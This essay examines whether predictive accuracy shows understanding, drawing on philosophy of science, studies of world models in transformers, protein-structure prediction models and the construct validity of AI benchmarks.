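Lunar eclipses follow a cycle of 223 lunar months, or about 18 years and 11 days. Babylonian scholars found this cycle by keeping records over many generations, and used it to work out when an eclipse was possible. Their methods were arithmetical and didn't depend on any idea of what darkens the moon. Greek thinkers in Ionia did have such ideas. In the sixth century BC, Anaximander described the sun and moon as openings in huge wheels of fire and thought that eclipses happened when an opening became blocked, but his account couldn't be used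 to forecast an eclipse.

In *Foresight and Understanding* (1961), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin argued from ancient astronomy that forecasting and understanding are different achievements. In his view, the Babylonians could forecast events in the sky without understanding them, while the Ionians tried to make sense of the sky but could forecast little.

The first half of this is convincing. The moon's orbit is tilted by about five degrees, so most full moons pass above or below the Earth's shadow. Without the tilt, there would be a lunar eclipse every month. Someone can work this out from knowing that the Earth's shadow causes eclipses, but not from the 223-month cycle alone. The Greek half is weaker because Anaximander's account was false, and asking a good question isn't enough for understanding the answer.

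Michael Scriven argued in *Explanation and Prediction in Evolutionary Theory* (1959) that people can explain events they could not have predicted. Hempel had held that an adequate explanation of an event would have allowed someone to predict it, given the same facts in advance. Scriven thought evolutionary theory was a counterexample. After a plain floods, a biologist can explain that some animals survived because they could swim. But the biologist could not have predicted this without knowing that a flood was coming, and floods can't be predicted from biological theory.

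Another of Scriven's examples is paresis, a brain disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis. He thought that a patient's syphilis explains his paresis, even though a doctor who knew about the infection would have predicted that he wouldn't get paresis, because most people with syphilis never do. Hempel replied that the infection is not a full explanation, because it doesn't explain why this patient got paresis and others with syphilis didn't.

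The flood example seems right, but it separates explanation from only one kind of prediction. The biologist can still predict that swimmers will have a better chance than burrowers if the plain floods, and a predictive test can include that condition in the question. A test can also ask about the past. Neil Shubin and colleagues reasoned that fossils of an animal between fish and land vertebrates should lie in rocks about 375 million years old, and in 2004 they found one, *Tiktaalik*, in Arctic Canada. Understanding evolution doesn't require knowing which species will exist in a million years, but someone who couldn't answer any conditional questions or questions about the past would have a weak claim to understand it.

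### Seeing what follows without calculating

The philosopher Henk de Regt treats rough prediction as part of understanding. His criterion, which Walters (2025) quotes in *Prediction and the Goal of Understanding*, is that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences "without performing exact calculations". One of his examples is the theory that a gas consists of moving molecules. Someone who finds it intelligible can see that heating a sealed container makes the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder, so the pressure must rise. Many of Mazur's physics students would have failed such a test, since they could solve the equations for a circuit but couldn't say which bulbs would get brighter.

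A person can also find a false theory intelligible. Hubert and Malfatti (2023), in *Towards Ideal Understanding*, give the example of an expert in astrology who thinks it is fantasy. De Regt's account doesn't credit such a person with understanding the world, because he also requires that the theory fit the evidence and be consistent. Hubert and Malfatti's main complaint is that skill in using a theory doesn't include knowing what the things it describes are made of, which they consider important.

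Hubert and Malfatti also argue that a theory can improve understanding without making any new predictions. Suppose physicists have an extremely accurate theory that unites quantum physics with gravity and contains 23 fundamental constants. A thousand years later, they replace it with a theory that makes exactly the same predictions using only three. It would be odd to deny that the new theory gives them a better understanding. If so, two theories could score the same on every possible predictive test and still differ in how well they help people understand. But Hubert and Malfatti still expect a theory that provides ideal understanding to predict reliably, mainly because predictive success gives scientists a reason to accept it.

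### Is prediction what understanding is for?

Walters ties prediction and understanding more closely by asking what understanding evolved to do. The abilities involved in understanding, such as organising information and answering "what if" questions, take effort, so they probably bring some benefit. That benefit can't just be more understanding, or the abilities would be useless to someone who already understood everything. Better prediction is a good candidate, because it would help even that person and because prediction tends to improve with expertise. Walters also appeals to *predictive processing*, a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts sensory input and corrects its model of the world when those predictions are wrong.

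Other philosophers think that prediction and understanding compete. Ecologists, for example, have statistical models that forecast well but are very hard to understand, and they lose some accuracy when they use simplified models that are easier to understand. An extreme case seems to support this view. Someone in a dark room where nothing ever happens can predict everything perfectly but understands nothing.

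Walters answers by imagining another room, whose occupant deals with the real world and effortlessly makes predictions that all come true, as if an oracle had supplied them. This room feels just as strange as the dark one, although its occupant seems to understand everything, so the strangeness must have another source. Walters suggests it comes from our expectation that the world will eventually surprise us. On this view, prediction and understanding don't conflict in principle, and a difficult model only takes more time and effort to understand.

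The oracle is weak support for this conclusion, because someone who only repeats its answers doesn't need to understand anything, like Block's chess player relaying the grandmasters' moves. The argument about evolution also has a gap. Being able to change things would benefit someone who already understood everything, so prediction isn't the only candidate for the purpose of understanding. Even if understanding does exist for the sake of prediction, accurate predictions can come from elsewhere. Walters gives a good reason to expect prediction and understanding to go together in people, who have limited time and memory. Whether they go together in a machine built purely to predict is a separate question, which researchers can study by training such machines on small worlds whose rules they know.

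### Taxi routes through an impossible city

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next direction in taxi routes through Manhattan. Their map has 4,580 intersections connected by 9,846 streets, each labelled with a compass direction. They wrote each route as a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north, north-east, east". One model learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and one from random routes.

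All three models did well by the usual measures. Their top prediction was a legal turn almost 100% of the time, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys.

A high rate of legal moves can be weak evidence of understanding. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, yet it makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

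A harder test uses pairs of routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination, so the same turns are possible from there whichever route the taxi took. The model trained on random routes accepted the same continuations for only half of these pairs, and the other two models did so for 10% or less.

The researchers also drew the map that each model's routes implied. Their method was similar to, but cruder than, the one Richens and colleagues used to recover world models from agents' choices. They had each model produce routes for 6,400 random journeys. Starting with the true intersections and no streets, they traced each route turn by turn. If a turn matched a real street, they added that street. If it didn't, they invented a street to whichever nearby intersection let the rest of the route continue for longest. They limited how long a street could be and how many could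 leave an intersection.

This procedure was lenient towards the models, but the maps were still impossible. The random-route model's map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors don't explain the result.

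The models also differed in how well they handled detours. The researchers replaced some of each model's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination, and counted how many routes were still valid.

| Share of turns replaced | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
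| 75% | 0% | 74% |

### A good map, and getting lost on it

Vafa and colleagues were mistaken about the random-route model when they concluded that the models were very far from having recovered the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined that model's internal activity and found a distinct pattern for almost every intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from the activity at least 90% of the time. They could also predict which intersection each street led to, with 89% accuracy on held-out intersections.

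The model also used this map. In one experiment, the taxi was one turn from its destination, and Beckmann and colleagues changed the model's internal activity to represent a different intersection, where another turn was correct. The model chose that turn in 93% of 200 trials. It never chose that turn without the change, and it did so 8% of the time when given the activity pattern of a random intersection.

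The model made illegal turns because it lost track of the taxi's position. Its patterns for different intersections overlap. When the pattern for the true position gets weak, the pattern for another intersection can override it, and the model may then make a turn that is legal only there. This happened mostly on long journeys that were still far from their destination, which were very rare in training. Training routes typically started nine moves from the destination, compared with 32 in the test that produced the map. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct pattern after every turn, the share of routes that stayed on real streets rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

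So the random-route model had a good map but sometimes lost track of its position on it. In the model trained on shortest routes, the same methods reliably identified only 12.7% of intersections and recovered 23.5% of streets. This contrast depends partly on how one measures it, because a simpler method in the original study had read the taxi's position correctly 91% of the time even in this model. Both models had chosen legal turns almost 100% of the time, so that score couldn't show which had a good map, although testing them with even a few detours clearly separated them.

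### A board inside the model

In the board game Othello, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip each other's discs. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on lists of moves, without telling it the rules or that there was a board. It learned to predict legal moves, and the researchers could read the position of the discs from its internal activity. When they altered the activity to represent a different position, the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal in that position. Nanda and colleagues (2023) later found the board easier to read when they labelled the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

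Vafa and colleagues ran the same kinds of tests they had used on the taxi models on two models trained by Li and colleagues, one on synthetic games and the other on championship games. When two openings led to the same board, the synthetic-game model almost always accepted the same continuations, scoring 0.98 out of 1. The championship-game model scored 0.00. Both models produced only legal games when they chose every move. After the researchers replaced 10% of the moves with random legal ones, 97% of the synthetic-game model's games were still legal, compared with 5% of the championship-game model's.

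Taxi routes show the same effect of training data. Good players and efficient drivers reach only a small share of the possible positions, so a system can predict their moves well without learning what happens in the rest. Random games and routes include unusual positions, where prediction is easier with a model of the board or the city. A system trained only on experts may therefore understand less than one trained on players who make poor moves.

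### What does a model learn from a few new examples?

A scientist who understands a domain can often extend a few observations to new cases. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* to build a test of a system's *inductive bias*, the kind of rule it tends to learn when the data allow several. A model that has learned how a domain works should favor rules that fit the domain's structure.

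The simplest domain is a line with five positions. The input is a sequence of instructions to move left, move right or stay put, and the *state* is the final position.

1. Give each of the five states a label, 0 or 1, at random.
2. Make a small data set of 100 labelled sequences, so that sequences with the same state always have the same label.
3. Train a copy of the model further on these examples, which is called fine-tuning.
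4. Have this copy label new sequences.
5. Do this for 100 data sets, and compare the labels for pairs of sequences.

If m(x) is the label a copy gives to sequence x, the two measures are

respecting state = P(m(x) = m(x′)), when x and x′ have the same state
distinguishing state = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′)), when x and x′ have different states

Both measures are needed, because a model that labelled everything 0 would score perfectly on respecting state but never distinguish one state from another. The researchers rescaled the measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They trained five types of neural network to predict the next move on the line or in Othello, where the state is the whole board, and then tested them.

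| Type of network | Line: respecting | Line: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

These scores are mediocre for models whose top predictions were legal 100% of the time on the line and more than 99% of the time in Othello. Learning to predict Othello moves didn't improve the transformer's scores. A transformer that hadn't been trained on any games scored 0.71 for respecting state and 0.84 for distinguishing it.

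Vafa and colleagues suggest that the models group together states that allow the same next moves. Two different Othello boards can have the same legal moves, and telling them apart does little to help a model predict those moves. The results support this. The transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 when they had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they didn't, and all the other networks showed a similar gap.

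This grouping doesn't prove that a model lacks a map of its domain. Beckmann and colleagues also found it in the random-route taxi model, where intersections with the same legal turns had similar patterns. The grouping even helped, because a model that confused two such intersections would still make a legal turn.

The probe's labels are also arbitrary, which makes a low score hard to interpret. An expert Othello player shown 100 games marked 0 or 1 at random and asked for a rule might well guess that it depended on the last move. On more natural tasks, learning to predict moves first clearly helped. When the researchers fine-tuned transformers to say which colour had more discs, the one with this earlier training was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one without it. The low probe scores are better evidence that a model doesn't use the board *by default* than that it has no representation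 of the board.

### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

The same researchers then turned to the planets. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which let him predict their positions very accurately. Later that century, Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation,

F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The law also applies to falling apples, tides and bodies that don't move in ellipses. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a transformer that could predict orbits as Kepler did had also learned something like Newton's law.

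After training on ten million simulated solar systems, the model predicted new ones almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² measures how well predictions fit the facts, and 1 is a perfect fit). But on a version of the probe for continuous quantities, it often gave similar answers for planets in very different states and different answers for planets in similar states.

They also fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet. For our own solar system, they provided 1% of the true forces, and the model predicted the rest poorly. In a larger experiment, they trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of systems. They then found the law its predictions followed by using symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of solar systems, which they called galaxies.

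| Sample | Formula that best fitted the predicted force |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't include distance. The model probably hadn't learned these particular formulas, because a program that has to fit a formula to poor predictions will produce odd results that vary from sample to sample. But the table does show that the predictions followed no single simple law.

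The researchers used a comparison to confirm that symbolic regression could have found the right law. They gave a very simple program the true masses, positions and velocities, and had it estimate each force from the two most similar examples it had seen. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from this program's predictions in all five samples.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the transformer saw only positions, and a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun. The researchers partly made up for this by including two true force values from each test orbit in the training data. In principle, those values are enough to work out the effect of the masses, leaving only the effect of distance to account for.

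They also tried three large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's position at 450 times and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the other forces. Most of the results were poor, but the prompt called the numbers "outcomes" and didn't say that they were forces. These models can state Newton's law, so their weakness here was failing to recognise that it applied, rather than not knowing it.

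### Kepler's way and Newton's way

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the way the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, about two million kilometres wide, and given the model a separate symbol for each one. The main problem, more than the intervals' width, is that at the start of training the symbols for neighbouring intervals are no more alike than those for opposite ends of the solar system, so the model has to learn from the data which places are close together.

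The model had learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues tried to read the coordinates from its representations of the symbols, they got an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A model without accurate distances can hardly calculate a force that depends on distance.

They therefore trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves, using a simpler simulation. Small errors tended to build up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away, but adding random noise to the positions during training largely fixed this. The new models predicted orbits well, which left open the question of how the models did it.

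The answer depended on how many past positions a model could see. To understand why, suppose a planet's last two positions are r₁ and r₂, and the time between observations is Δt. For short intervals, the next position is approximately

r₃ = 2r₂ − r₁ + a(Δt)²

The first two terms give the planet's position if it continued in a straight line at the same speed. The last term is the effect of gravity, where a is the acceleration, or the force per unit of the planet's mass. A model given only two positions therefore needs something equivalent to the force, while a model given a hundred can instead work out the shape of the ellipse and follow it.

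| Quantity inside the model | Model sees 2 positions | Model sees 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | R² about 0.999 | R² about 0.9 |
| Shape of the ellipse | R² about 0.9 | R² about 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the short context produced a Newtonian model and the long context produced a Keplerian one. Both predicted orbits well, but the Keplerian model was more accurate because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two points. As with LOOK-UP and EQUATION, anyone judging by the score alone would have preferred the system that contained less of the explanation.

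Calling the short-context model "Newtonian" overstates what Liu and colleagues showed. They chose a context of two positions because they already knew that Newton's laws need no more. They also showed only that the force could be read from the model's internal activity, which is weaker than showing that the model uses it, as Beckmann and colleagues did for the taxi's position. Every orbit in their data was around the same sun. Newton's law implies that a planet on a circular orbit would leave and never come back if the sun suddenly lost half its mass, but a model trained on only one sun would have no basis for predicting this.

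Someone who thinks understanding is an ability could accept all of this and say the test was too narrow. If a passing star knocked a planet off course, the short-context model should recover after two new positions, while the other would still be using many positions from the old ellipse. The model closer to Newton would then predict better. This reply works for orbits but not for Hubert and Malfatti's two theories of physics, which agree about everything. Anyone who thinks the simpler theory gives a better understanding therefore has to accept that understanding involves more than prediction.

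### Drugs that stay in a pocket that has gone

Models that predict the shapes of proteins are among the most successful scientific uses of AI. A protein is a chain of units called amino acids, folded into a particular shape. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on the protein's surface, called the binding site. Newer models predict both the protein's shape and the position of a small molecule attached to it. On one benchmark, AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, placed about 81% of molecules within two ångströms (two ten-millionths of a millimetre) of their true position. The best earlier method reached 38%.

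Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested whether such predictions depend on the forces that hold the molecule in place. They began with CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged amino acids in the binding site help to hold it. The researchers replaced all the amino acids in the site in one of three ways: with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes nearly everything that held the ATP; with phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the site; or with amino acids whose properties were unlike those of the originals.

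With glycine, all four models tested still put the ATP in the same place. With phenylalanine, two of the models left it entirely inside a pocket that should have had no room for it, and some predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so memorization might explain this. But when the researchers tested a second protein, MEK1, with a drug-like molecule that wasn't in the training data, three of the four models again gave nearly the same prediction however the pocket was changed, and the fourth was wrong even before any changes.

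They then repeated the three changes on 285 complexes with AlphaFold 3. Among the model's most confident predictions, 78% were correct for the unaltered protein. After the changes, between 42% and 52% still had the molecule in its original position.

Nobody made these altered proteins in a laboratory, so the right answers aren't known for certain. A pocket lined with glycine might still hold some molecules weakly. A model of this kind also has to put the molecule somewhere, and it was trained on complexes that scientists had observed, in which the molecule does bind. The overlapping atoms are more clearly errors. But chemistry did have some effect on the predictions. When Masters and colleagues altered a sugar molecule instead of the protein, so that the sugar fitted its pocket less and less well, one model moved it out after the first change, two did so gradually, and one mostly left it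 where it was.

A later study, *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick, 2026), found something similar in the predicted shape of the protein itself. It replaced up to 70% of the amino acids in 200 proteins with ones chosen to do as much damage as possible. With 40% replaced, AlphaFold 3 on average still predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins. Many pairs of natural proteins differ this much and share a fold, but evolution kept only changes that the protein could tolerate, whereas the changes in this study were meant to disrupt it.

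The strongest evidence comes from 15 proteins that experiments had shown to switch folds when particular amino acids change. When Feldman and colleagues changed the relevant parts of these proteins, the predicted shapes mostly stayed the same. AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of natural proteins extremely well, which is what most biologists need from it. But a chemist who wants to know whether a mutation will stop a drug from working needs a prediction for an altered protein, and accuracy on natural proteins is much weaker evidence that this prediction will be right.

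## What must a test include before a score supports a claim of understanding?

A chemist who uses AlphaFold 3 on a mutated protein is relying on the model's record on natural ones. Whether that is reasonable is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for qualities such as personality that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. Validity depends on the claim as well as the test. A spelling test can be good evidence that a child can spell but poor evidence that she is intelligent.

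### From answers to a use outside the test

Someone who trusts a model with arithmetic because it did well on a benchmark has made three inferences: from the model's answers to a score, from the score to an ability, and from the ability to how the model will do elsewhere.

A score can mislead if the marking rejects correct answers. Benny's answer key accepted only one of 1/2 and 2/4, and a program that checks for an exact match can likewise reject an AI system's correct answer. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared their rankings of models with those from an earlier project that had used the same benchmarks but different prompts. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on four that required a written answer in an exact form, probably because the prompts led to differently formatted answers. These figures are rough because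 only three models were in both projects.

Even a correctly marked score can come from cues or memory, and the choice of questions can also make a system look more capable than it is. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that doesn't allow calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score doesn't predict how well a model will handle larger numbers.

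The last inference often rests on what we know about people. Chen and colleagues discuss the bar exam, which American law graduates take before they can practise. A good score suggests that a graduate knows the law, and we can usually assume they have some relevant experience too. GPT-4 scored in the top 10% but had no legal experience, and its score may not reflect what the exam tests in people, the ability to handle new cases.

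### What 445 benchmarks left out

Bean and colleagues studied how carefully researchers make these inferences by having 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| What the benchmark's creators did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the quality they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
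| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Chose at least some questions at random | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Of the definitions counted in the first figure, 47.8% were contested, as with "harmlessness", so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. A contested definition isn't necessarily a fault, since people also disagree about what understanding is, but readers need to know which definition the creators had in mind. The low figure for random selection also matters, because the usual bounds on a system's error rate assume a random sample of questions.

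These percentages are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define the quality, including what it leaves out, and measure its parts separately.
2. Control for other skills that affect the score, such as following a strict answer format.
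3. Choose questions that represent the whole task.
4. If the questions come from an older test, explain its weaknesses and compare the results.
5. Check for contamination and keep some questions private.
6. Report uncertainty and use statistics to compare models.
7. Study the mistakes to see whether they come from the quality being tested.
8. Explain why the test supports the claim.

Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K, the grade-school arithmetic problems that Mirzadeh and colleagues altered. GSM8K's creators wrote new problems, had people check them and reported results over several runs. They attributed the difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but didn't measure the two separately. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics problems, but that its connection to "logical reasoning" is less clear.

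### Separating hard questions from weak systems

A percentage depends on how hard the questions were as well as how able the system is. Suppose model A gets 80% on one mechanics test and model B gets 60% on another. B might still be the better model. *Item response theory*, a method from psychological testing, deals with this by placing each system's ability, θ, and each question's difficulty, β, on the same scale. In the simplest version, only the difference between them matters:

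P(right answer) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β))

If a test-taker's ability equals a question's difficulty, the chance of a right answer is 50%. Suppose every question on A's test has a difficulty of −1 and every question on B's has a difficulty of 1. Then A's score implies an ability of about 0.4, and B's implies about 1.4. The formula predicts that A would get 35% on B's test, while B would get 92% on A's.

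Nobody knows in advance how difficult the questions are, so a program estimates their difficulty together with the systems' abilities, by finding the values that best fit a table of which systems got which questions right. The two tests need a link, such as a group of other models that took both. Otherwise, B's lower score could equally well come from harder questions or a weaker model.

A fuller version, which Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains and adapts, adds two numbers for each question:

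P(right answer) = c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^−α(θ − β))

Here c is the chance of guessing correctly, which is 0.25 when there are four options, and α is the question's *discrimination*, or how sharply it separates stronger systems from weaker ones. If α is 2 and c is 0, a system one unit above the question's difficulty gets it right 88% of the time, and a system one unit below gets it right 12% of the time. If α is 0.5, those figures are 62% and 38%, so a single answer is much weaker evidence of ability.

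The method gives each system's ability a number but doesn't show what that ability is. If the longest option were always correct, θ would measure how often a system picks the longest option. The simple version also assumes that the same questions are hard for all systems. But Kelly and colleagues found that AI models tended to do best on the kinds of question that people found hardest, so difficulties estimated from students' answers could be quite wrong for an AI system.

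### What do benchmarks turn out to measure?

If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the other. Psychologists call this *convergent validity*. Scores on the two should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a test of something else, such as factual knowledge. Psychologists call this *discriminant validity*.

Desai and colleagues checked both by testing 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 48 of which gave usable rankings. Rankings from reasoning benchmarks agreed with those from knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with each other. Rankings from benchmarks that shared a safety label, such as bias or refusing harmful requests, often agreed only weakly.

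How benchmarks were scored affected their agreement about twice as much as the quality they were supposed to measure. When Desai and colleagues divided the benchmarks into those marked by another language model and the rest, being designed to measure the same quality no longer predicted closer agreement. Two tests of different things may therefore produce similar rankings partly because the same kind of judge marked them.

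Accuracy on the bias benchmark BBQ is an example of a mislabeled score. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that we can't tell. A biased model might say John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks.

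*BenchMIRT*, released by the research institute Ai2 in September 2026, led to the same conclusion about BBQ through a different method. It uses a form of item response theory in which each system can have several abilities instead of one. Ai2 applied it to the results of 100 models on 16 benchmarks, with more than 34,000 questions in total, without specifying what any benchmark was meant to measure. Two main abilities emerged, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning.

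WMDP tests models for dangerous knowledge in subjects such as biology and hacking. When it is used as a safety test, a model scores higher if it doesn't supply that knowledge. Models that were better at general reasoning scored lower, so a weak model could look safe just because it didn't know the answers.

BenchMIRT found two abilities, reasoning and safety, which is unsurprising because Ai2 had chosen six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks. The result doesn't show that language models have only these two abilities. An understanding of mechanics could appear as a separate ability only if the data included many mechanics questions and some models that were unusually good or bad at them.

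Agreement between two benchmarks doesn't show that they measure the same thing. Children with bigger feet tend to know more words, because both feet and vocabulary grow with age. Model size could similarly raise scores for both knowledge and reasoning.

Kearns investigated this possibility using the scores of 4,395 models on 19 kinds of puzzle. In a standard analysis, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variation the puzzles shared, and larger models tended to score higher on it. When Kearns added each model's size to the analysis and let scores follow an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%.

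Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a proxy for size. But a version with only the S-shaped curve and no information about size gave almost the same three figures (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve probably explains most of the change. The new analysis also predicted scores on unseen kinds of puzzle somewhat better than a rival method, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The thesis does show that the number of abilities a researcher finds can depend heavily on the statistical method.

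If the same models lead on every benchmark, a high score in mechanics is weak evidence of anything specific to mechanics. A model with a high score may still understand mechanics, just as a student who is good at everything may understand it very well.

### Are rankings more trustworthy than scores?

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt thinks benchmarks have been better at ranking models than at measuring them. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) cites his description of benchmarks as the "iron rule" of machine learning, because researchers usually accept a new method only if it beats the best existing score. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he believes benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed.

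Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, his work from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, explains that statisticians advised researchers to keep test questions locked away, but researchers put them on the internet and competed on them for years. ImageNet, a benchmark in which programs identify what is in a photograph, still supported real progress for nearly a decade, even though this practice should have produced programs that were good at little except the test.

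His evidence is that rankings carried over from one set of pictures to another. Programs that did better on ImageNet also tended to do better on other sets, including CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures. Researchers also built ImageNot, a deliberately different collection drawn from messy web data, and when they retrained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. The accuracy figures didn't carry over, even between similar sets.

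Hardt thinks rankings are less reliable for language models, because a weaker model can rank higher if its training happened to include more material like the test. He suggests giving every model the same extra training on the task first. This makes the comparison fairer, but the test then measures what a model can do after preparation rather than what it understands now.

A second problem arises when a leaderboard combines many tasks. Suppose it averages each model's rank across three tasks. With only two models, A wins the first two tasks and B wins the third, so A leads. Now add two weak models, C and D, which come last on the first two tasks but beat A on the third.

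| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |

B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt compares such benchmarks to elections and argues that the more varied the tasks, the more sensitive the ranking must be to irrelevant changes like this.

He also doubts that AI judges can replace people in testing the best models. Statistical methods can correct a judge's bias using a small number of answers marked by people. But when the model being tested is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-marked answers would.

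Even a perfectly stable ranking can't establish understanding, although Hardt's case for rankings on older benchmarks is persuasive. The best student in a class may still believe that a truck hits a car harder than the car hits the truck. To show that a system understands something, a tester needs a standard that doesn't depend on who else took the test. That requires absolute scores, which Hardt trusts less than rankings.

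### Learning an unfamiliar world by acting in it

Most benchmarks put everything the system needs into the question. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, instead tests whether a system can learn by trying actions and seeing what happens. It uses small turn-based games on a coloured grid. The games come without instructions, so a player has to discover what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. They are designed to require no language or specialist knowledge.

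The foundation tested the games on people and reported that people could solve all of them. It scores AI systems by how efficiently they use actions compared with people. At the launch, leading AI systems scored below 1%. That early figure doesn't measure what the much stronger models of late 2026 can do.

A hypothetical game with a blue square, a red wall and a row of buttons illustrates why the number of actions matters. Some buttons move the square and one changes its colour. A player who discovers that squares can pass through walls of their own colour will cross a green wall on the next level almost immediately. A program that presses buttons at random may also get across, but it will take many more actions.

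Doing well on new, unpublished games of this kind would be good evidence that a system can learn rules from its own experiments, since memorized answers would be little help. Pressing a button is an intervention in roughly Woodward's sense, so the player can find out what causes what.

Success wouldn't show that the system understands mechanics, medicine or any other real subject. A high score might also reflect practice, since a developer could train a model on thousands of similar games. And if the model relies on separate software to record the grid and search for moves, the score reflects the performance of both.

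Failure is harder to interpret, because a system that plays badly may have misunderstood the rules, guessed the wrong aim or misread the grid. A tester could narrow down the cause by telling the system the aim and describing the grid in words.

### Testing a claim about mechanics

Suppose a company says that its model, M, understands introductory mechanics. The company may have to narrow this claim at any of the five steps in Chen and colleagues' procedure.

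**The tester must name the system being tested.** For example, they might test one version of a model without a calculator or web search, and record its settings and prompts. If the company won't say whether its product sends different questions to different models, the claim can only be about the product as it was on the day of the test.

**The tester must name the target.** "Introductory mechanics" could mean the description of motion, Newton's three laws, momentum and energy, as applied to everyday objects. The test then needs questions on each of these topics. If it has none on momentum, the claim of understanding can't include momentum.

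An existing test may not match the target well. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues, 2026) has 99 questions on high-school forces and interactions, divided almost equally between recall, concepts and applications. The American standards it follows include electric and magnetic forces in this area, so a score on all 99 questions wouldn't be a score for mechanics alone.

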